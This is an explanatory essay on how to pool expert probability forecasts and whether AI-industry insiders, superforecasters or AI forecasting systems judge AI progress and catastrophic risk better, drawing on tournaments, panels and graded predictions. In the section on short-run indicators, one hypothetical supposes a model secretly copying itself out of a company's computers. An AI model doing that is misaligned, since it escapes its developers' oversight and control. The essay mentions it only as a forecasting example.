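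The median has also done well in public health. During the Covid pandemic, many research teams sent weekly forecasts of US cases and deaths to a shared hub. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States*, Ray and colleagues (2023) compared ways of combining these forecasts. Some forecasts were far from the reported data, and accurate teams did not always stay accurate. Ray and colleagues concluded that an equally weighted median was a good choice under those conditions. Giving more weight to the better teams could help when their record was stable.

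For the probability of a rare disaster, though, the median's resistance to outliers can be a weakness. If nine experts say 0.1% and the tenth says 30% because of a test result that only they have seen, the median is still 0.1%, and the most important evidence has no effect on it. Officials should find out why an estimate is extreme before choosing a rule that discards it.

### Averaging a few top performers

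Giving equal weight to the judgments of a small, select group is a compromise between trusting one person and including everyone. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) tested this approach in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, using simulations and 90 existing datasets. They ranked people by an indicator of ability, such as accuracy on several recent questions, and averaged the judgments of the top few. Groups of five gave very accurate answers across a wide range of settings. The analyst needs only a rough ranking, and the result never depends on one person alone.

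A recent tournament for AI forecasters produced a similar pattern. The forecasting website Metaculus compares AI programs, called bots, with ten professional forecasters who have strong records. In the summer 2026 round, the team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The 0.26-point difference was far too small to be statistically significant.

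For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

If the professionals gave 60% to the outcome that occurred, a score of −0.26 means the bots gave it 59.8%, and a score of −12.08 means they gave it about 53%.

In the spring round, Metaculus ranked the bots on about 200 questions that the professionals did not answer, then tested the top ten on 99 others. If it chose the summer team the same way, luck on the test questions did not affect which bots it picked, so the selection did not make the comparison unfair.

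In the spring round, the top bot alone scored 4.5 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots were generally about 2 points below. Results worsened as teams grew beyond ten. Metaculus used the median to combine yes-or-no forecasts, but a median is unreliable when most team members are weak forecasters. Many bots also rely on the same language models, so extra members may repeat the team's existing mistakes more often than they cancel them.

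A panel of invited specialists should contain fewer poor forecasters than a tournament that anyone can enter, so it may lose less accuracy by including everyone. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a pooled forecast by how many people contributed to it.

### Moving pooled probabilities away from 50%

An average can be too cautious even when every forecaster is sensible. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each then sees a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%. Someone who had seen both pieces would square the odds of 7 to 3 to get 49 to 9, or about 84%.

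Analysts can correct for this by making the pooled probability more extreme:

adjusted odds = (pooled odds)ᵃ

When *a* is 1, the forecast doesn't change. When *a* is 2, 70% becomes 84%, which is right for the two forecasters with separate evidence. If both had seen the same evidence, 70% would have been right. The correct value of *a* therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share.

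In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron and colleagues (2014) give another reason to move the average forecast away from 50%. Random errors push the mean towards 50%, because someone who should say 98% can err upwards by only two points but downwards by many more.

The correction has worked on political questions. Satopää and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a rule that takes the geometric mean of the odds and raises it to a power. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, the rule was more accurate than several widely used alternatives.

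Applying the same correction to catastrophic risk could be dangerous, because moving a low probability away from 50% moves it towards zero. With *a* equal to 2, a pooled estimate of 5% falls to 0.28%. Analysts would normally choose *a* by seeing what worked on past questions, but a value that suits elections may be badly wrong for rare disasters. AI insiders also share much of their evidence, which is a reason to keep *a* close to 1.

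### Answers that are more popular than expected

Sometimes only a minority knows the truth. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to find such minorities. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The analyst then chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted.

The method's best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. Suppose 60% say yes and predict that 10% will say no, while the other 40% say no and predict that 30% will. The average prediction for "no" is 18%, but its actual share is 40%. The method picks "no" because it is more common than predicted, even though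 the majority said yes.

Across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, general knowledge and art prices, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It works by finding people who know something that others don't, and who realise that others don't know it. It could help establish, for example, whether a company has already seen a certain failure in its tests. It is less useful for judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050, because no informed minority has the answer.

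### Discussion before averaging

Panels can also let members revise their judgments before pooling them. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 people saw one another's estimates on factual questions and then revised their own. The estimates became more alike, but the group did not become more accurate. An official who saw only the final answers could have mistaken their similarity for a sign of accuracy.

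In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that discussion in small groups made averaged answers much more accurate. They asked 5,180 people at a live event questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The participants then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the initial individual answers.

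The two experiments differ in what people exchanged. Seeing someone else's number gives a person a reason to move towards it but no way to tell how reliable it is. In conversation, someone with a sound method for estimating a tower's height can explain it, and someone who guessed can say so. The lesson for a panel on AI risk is to exchange reasons as well as numbers. But a good argument can help people answer general-knowledge questions, and discussion may help less where nobody has a reliable method.

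### A million crowd forecasts

In October 2026 the journal PNAS published the largest study of collective forecasts so far. Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. The forecasts covered twelve fields over ten years. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok 2026) quotes the main finding that events the platforms gave a probability of *p*% happened approximately *p*% of the time. *The knowability of the future*, which appears to be an earlier version of the paper, adds that the forecasts became well calibrated early, when information was still scarce.

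The study did not compare pooling rules on the same questions, so it cannot show which is best. But the platforms combine opinions very differently. A market gives more influence to people who stake more money, while Metaculus takes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Their similar results suggest that more than one rule can produce good calibration when many people forecast questions that will soon have answers.

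Good calibration overall can hide errors in particular fields. The platforms overestimated the chance of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chance of those connected with elections, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Averages also depend on which subjects people bet on most. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) counts 43.2 million sports trades on Kalshi, one of the platforms, where sport is the dominant subject. A good overall record there would give an official little reason to trust its forecasts about war.

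Accuracy is also hard to judge while some long-term questions remain open. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by 2030. By 2026, ten have happened and those ten questions have closed. The other 90 stay open because the events could still happen. An analyst who examines only the closed questions will find that every event given a 30% chance happened, and will wrongly conclude that the forecasts were far too low.

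*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows this effect on Metaculus. Of the 2,018 events in its August 2024 sample, only 35 had a scheduled date still in the future. Those 35 had closed early, and including them visibly changed the measured calibration. The PNAS study also used closed questions, so its results are most reliable for events with a fixed date in the near future. Forecasts about whether AI will reach some level of danger by 2040 are unusually vulnerable to this mistake.

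### When equal weighting is the safer choice

A simple calculation shows how good a test must be before weighting experts by their scores helps. Suppose two experts make independent errors with no consistent bias, and the typical squared error is 100 for the better expert and 200 for the other.

| Weights (better expert, other expert) | Squared error of the pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| Half each | 75 |
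| Two-thirds, one-third (the best possible) | 67 |
| One-third, two-thirds (the wrong way round) | 100 |
| All the weight to the better expert | 100 |

The best weights remove 8 points of error compared with equal weighting, but assigning them to the wrong experts adds 25. The weights therefore reduce error on average only if the test identifies the better expert more than 75% of the time. For two such experts, this threshold is the same whatever the gap between them, provided the analyst knows the gap's size and uses the best weights for it. But a larger gap is easier to detect, which helps explain why performance weighting does best when one expert stands out. The last row shows that extreme weights can increase error, since relying only on the better of two similar experts is worse than averaging them.

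Equal weighting is the safer choice when a panel has answered only a handful of calibration questions, when those questions are very different from the target questions, or when even the top scorer did badly. It is also safer when the main danger is too narrow a range, as it often is in disaster planning. Performance weighting is easier to justify when the panel has answered 15 or more closely related questions, one or two members did much better than the rest, and the advantage holds on questions not used to set the weights.

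Organisers should choose the weighting rule before they see the answers to the target questions, so that they can't pick the one that gives the result they want. They can still publish the results under both rules. If equal weighting gives 8% and performance weighting gives 3%, readers will know that the lower figure depends on the calibration test, and can look at the test's questions to decide whether to trust it.

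## Whether insiders forecast AI better

Testing experts on near-term questions helps policymakers weigh their opinions on catastrophic AI risk only if people who forecast the next few years well also judge distant dangers well. Insiders might do both better because they see new models first, but researchers have not published a large comparison of company employees and outsiders on the same questions. The available evidence covers AI specialists in general, a few prominent company leaders and, more recently, AI systems that make forecasts.

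### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 domain experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other large risks. The tournament had 172 questions, some to be resolved within two years and others about the rest of the century.

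They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and also written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The two groups' median estimates for the period to 2100 differed most on AI:

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
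| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in months of argument. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to do so for pandemics and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from how fragile people think the world is in general, rather than from what they know about AI.

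The format may also have made persuasion harder. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled waiting more than a week for replies and working in teams of a dozen people, mostly anonymous. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about extinction.

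Two analysts used applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as a "domain expert", so an academic who had never seen an unreleased model could qualify. The results show how specialists compare with skilled generalists, but not whether access to a company's internal tests improves a forecast.

### How the forecasts scored in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

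| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

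If these four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from better language models. If they count as a single surprise, the experts' advantage is only about 3 to 1.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a habit of expecting a lot from technology.

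Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Well-educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so expertise or forecasting skill helped.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. An official who receives an insider's forecast should compare it with a trend line before giving the insider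 credit for it.

### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risks by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of these risks.

This result weakens the case for performance weighting on catastrophic risk. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold the same range of views, weighting a very large panel by accuracy will give about the same pooled estimate as weighting everyone equally. In a panel of twelve, weighting by accuracy could change the estimate a lot, but the direction would depend on whether the top scorer happened to be an optimist or a pessimist.

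The result also makes it harder for people worried about AI to discount superforecasters' 0.38% on the grounds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and for sceptics to claim that only poor forecasters give high estimates. However, the scores cover all subjects together, and accuracy on AI questions alone might be more revealing.

A correlation near zero doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over. Nobody knows the true long-run risks, so the comparison can show only whether better forecasters hold different opinions, not whether their opinions are right. And 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose that luck explains three-quarters of the differences between participants' scores. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as about 0.15, because luck blurs the measure of skill:

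observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the differences due to skill) = 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

With 169 participants, chance alone can produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the tournament could have missed a modest relationship. More of its questions close in 2030, which will allow a better test and show whether people who forecast well two years ahead also forecast well eight years ahead.

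### Who is on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people every month. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The organisers pay more for accurate forecasts, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey.

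Few of the experts are insiders. Of the 1,640 people in the AI industry on the organisers' list, 57 (3.5%) completed at least one survey, compared with about 11% of policy specialists and 9% of computer scientists and economists. By current job, the panel had 76 industry members at its launch, 20 of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. Murphy and colleagues adjust the results for visible differences between the people who joined and the people they wanted to reach, but they can't correct for anything nobody recorded, such as how free an employee feels to discuss AI.

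In the first three surveys, the four kinds of expert made similar forecasts about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between them were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. This is some evidence against the idea that industry staff expect much faster progress than economists. The evidence is weaker for employees of the leading companies, because they made up only 20 of the 339 panel members. With that few, an analyst could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more.

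### How the panel's views changed

In April and May 2026 the organisers repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took both surveys:

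| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters' average forecast moved almost twice as far as the experts', so the gap between the groups halved. Individual participants moved in both directions, with 15% raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one level.

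The panel still expected much slower progress than company leaders did. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it came. Superforecasters said 2047. The definition was strict, requiring a system to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

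### The panel's forecasts of major AI risks

In May and June 2026 the organisers asked about AI disasters of different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. So although superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, they were slightly more worried about a serious accident or attack in 2026.

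The organisers also asked about a far worse event, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They described a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and another where it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The median expert's estimates depended heavily on which one panellists had to assume:

| Catastrophe by the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
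|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Conditional forecasts like these help to separate what a short-run record can test from what it can't. As a rough illustration, ignore intermediate speeds of progress and let *q* be the chance that progress is rapid:

risk by 2100 = *q* × 10% + (1 − *q*) × 2%

If *q* rises from 20% to 60%, the risk rises from 3.6% to 6.8%. Researchers can score forecasts of near-term AI progress, and those scores are a good guide to whose estimate of *q* to trust. They are a much weaker guide to whose estimates of the conditional risks (10% and 2%) to trust, because those risks depend on how well society copes. An insider who has seen the next model might therefore deserve extra weight on *q* but not on the conditional risks.

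The published highlights of this survey give one figure for all experts, with no separate estimate for industry members. They also show how much a forecast can depend on its exact wording. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

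### Early results from the panel

Many of the panel's forecasts about AI progress have already proved too low. In the review *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, panel member Todd (2026) compares several of these forecasts with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Median expert: 75% solved by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
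| A Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics | Median expert: 60% chance that AI solves or substantially helps to solve one by 2040 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: about 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

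The Millennium Prize result fits a 60% forecast better than a low one, but a single event can't show whether 60% was the right number. A quarter of the experts had given the result less than a 30% chance, and another quarter had given it more than 81%. Todd had given it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast date was about 2054.

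Specialists outside the companies made similar mistakes even when they followed the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at the evaluator METR, forecast that by the end of the year the best model would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. Extending the existing trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March the estimate for a new Anthropic model was already about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

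Forecasters did better on the economy. As Todd notes, most expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test scores exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam found that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from test results were 33 times as long as those in data from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from inside Google.

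An insider who knows how models perform on real work could correct outsiders who rely on test scores. Whether a group "underestimated AI" therefore depends on whether it was forecasting test results, revenue, daily work or the economy. For catastrophic risk, the relevant questions would concern dangerous abilities in realistic conditions, and the panel has scored few of those.

### Company leaders' predictions

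Company leaders are the most visible insiders, and people disagree about their record. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, because events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The AI Forecast Ledger's website, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), grades well-known predictions and marks all three of its settled forecasts by company leaders as missed.

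Both assessments can be correct. If a leader says something will happen by June and it happens in December, the website records a complete miss, while Todd records an error of six months. Officials planning regulation usually care more about the size of the error, since a rule that takes two years to write would be too late whether the event came in June or December.

One of the missed forecasts is Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, with a deadline in 2025. Whether a prediction like this comes true depends on several choices:

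- **Whose code?** AI might write 90% of the new code at one AI company and 30% across all companies.
- **What counts as writing it?** A programmer might plan the work in detail and rewrite part of the result.
- **What is the unit?** AI could write 90% of the lines but only half of the finished changes, if people still handle the difficult ones.

A grader might mark the prediction correct on the narrow reading but would mark it wrong on the broad one. Even a correct prediction would be weak evidence of how many programmers a company needs, because writing lines of code is only part of their job.

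Hedged wording also makes forecasts hard to score. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed. But someone whose estimate had risen from 5% to 15% could truthfully have used the same words, and a 15% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen.

Graders sometimes measure something other than what the speaker predicted. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training new ones. The website counts this as wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against his advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show how well machines read scans.

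The choice of predictions matters as much as the grading. The AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and one had come true. The website picks "the loudest" predictions, so these five aren't a random sample. Even if they were a random sample of public predictions, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so nobody can have a good record in it. Its entries go back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

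Someone could also collect cases that make sceptics look hopeless at forecasting. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

A detailed scenario is harder to cherry-pick because it makes many predictions at once. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described how AI might advance over the following years. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had worked at OpenAI. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, and later raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, and the result depended on the method. Averaging first within categories gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of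 75% and a median of 84%.

The scenario was too slow on some other measures and far too fast on others. In it, the largest AI company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But Naam calculates that the scenario implied AI could handle tasks more than 100 times as long as those AI was completing inside OpenAI and Google. Judging company leaders fairly would require recording their forecasts in advance, with probabilities and exact definitions, and later scoring every one.

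### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check in time

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 before officials have to act, so researchers have tried rewarding people for predicting a later opinion, one another's forecasts, and events that should reveal who is right.

Organisers can give a vague question a definite answer by asking what a panel of experts will believe on a given date. One of the tournament's questions asked whether a single person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A panel is less likely than one person to hold an eccentric view, but its members may still share a mistake, and forecasters then earn money for predicting it.

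People can also misread survey results. In its first survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked members what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a slow, moderate or rapid scenario of AI progress. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues initially described as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match it.

In November 2025 readers of an online forum objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have an 80% chance of winning. The same applies to the panel. Suppose one member thinks there is a 20% chance that the rapid scenario will clearly happen, in which case 90% of panellists would choose it, and an 80% chance that it clearly won't, in which case 10% would. The expected vote share is

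0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

Another member might be certain that the panel will split 26% to 74% against the rapid scenario. Both would answer 26%, although the first gives the scenario a 20% chance of winning the vote and the second gives it none. Forum readers had also pointed out that the best-fitting scenario may still fit badly, so choosing it doesn't mean everything in it came true. The institute corrected its report within weeks and now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

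Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. If two groups can't communicate, each may do best by forecasting as accurately as it can and assuming the other will do the same. The tournament paid bonuses for such predictions to test whether skill at them is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. Participants who predicted others best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

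This doesn't show that the lower estimates were more accurate, since people with moderate opinions may find it easier to guess what others think. Reciprocal scoring can also discourage insiders from sharing what only they know. Suppose an employee has seen an alarming test result and believes the risk is 20%, but knows that outsiders will say 2%. The employee scores best by answering 2%, so policymakers never learn about the test result. The method works best when everyone has the same evidence.

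**Short-run indicators.** Organisers can instead look for near-term events to which the two sides assign different probabilities. Suppose people who worry about AI give a 60% chance that a model will secretly copy itself out of a company's computers by 2028, and sceptics give 20%. If it happens, the odds that the worried side has the better theory triple. If it doesn't, they halve, since 40% ÷ 80% = 0.5. If both sides give 40%, the outcome is not evidence for either side.

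Good indicators are scarce. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI mostly agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, even though their estimates of extinction risk were far apart. They therefore disagreed mainly about what the same near-term progress would lead to. Insiders could help organisers find better indicators, because they know which failures would most surprise people at their companies.

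### AI forecasters as an outside check

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. These included systems from the start-up Cassi AI, Google DeepMind and xAI. On questions taken from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

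Critics have good reason to object to that comparison, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimates statistically how they would do today. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race against people who left the track two years ago. Good Judgment maintains the list of superforecasters, so it has an interest in their reputation. But the institute itself acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

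The other objection is that forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price for questions that come from prediction platforms. By August the test had included 527 forecasters, and 442 did worse than the price they were shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. A system that copied the price would have done as well as the leaders, but questions about AI catastrophe have no reliable price to copy.

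Live contests against people provide stronger evidence. In the Metaculus tournaments described earlier, the best bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. They had almost caught up by the summer of 2026, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville, who now works with a company that builds such bots, had written a year earlier that they could not compete with the best people.

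Leading human and AI forecasters seem weaker on the questions that matter most here. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they have underestimated AI progress every year. In early summer they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. About a year ago, AI systems were also much worse at conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident. Officials need answers to such questions when they choose a policy.

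In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz tested language models as substitutes for a panel of experts. They gave the models the results of various AI agents on three hacking tests, hid one result and asked the models to estimate it. The two most advanced models they used were off by about 5 percentage points on average, while averaging the other results was off by 12 to 20 points. Without the agents' names, however, the models' estimates were little better than noise, or worse, so the models were relying on what they had learned about particular AI systems.

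The models' ranges were much less reliable than their best estimates, containing the true answer between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies of human experts, two on AI-enabled cyberattacks and one on rising sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. The largest differences were on the distant, open-ended questions that every panel found hardest. In a ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz traced one large disagreement to an ambiguous question. They reworded it and asked again, much faster than they could have organised another round with human experts.

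This makes AI forecasters useful for checking an insider's reasoning, though they can't replace the insider's knowledge. Suppose an insider gives a 40% chance that a company's model will cause a serious security incident within a year, and an AI forecaster with only public information gives 10%. An official could use a secure system to give the forecaster the test results that alarmed the insider. If its estimate rises to 35%, most of the difference comes from evidence an auditor can verify. If it stays at 10%, the official should ask the insider what else supports the 40%.

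The AI forecaster may have missed something, so officials should question its answer further rather than treat it as final. They should also use systems from several developers, because a model trained by an AI company may reflect that company's assumptions about its own safety.
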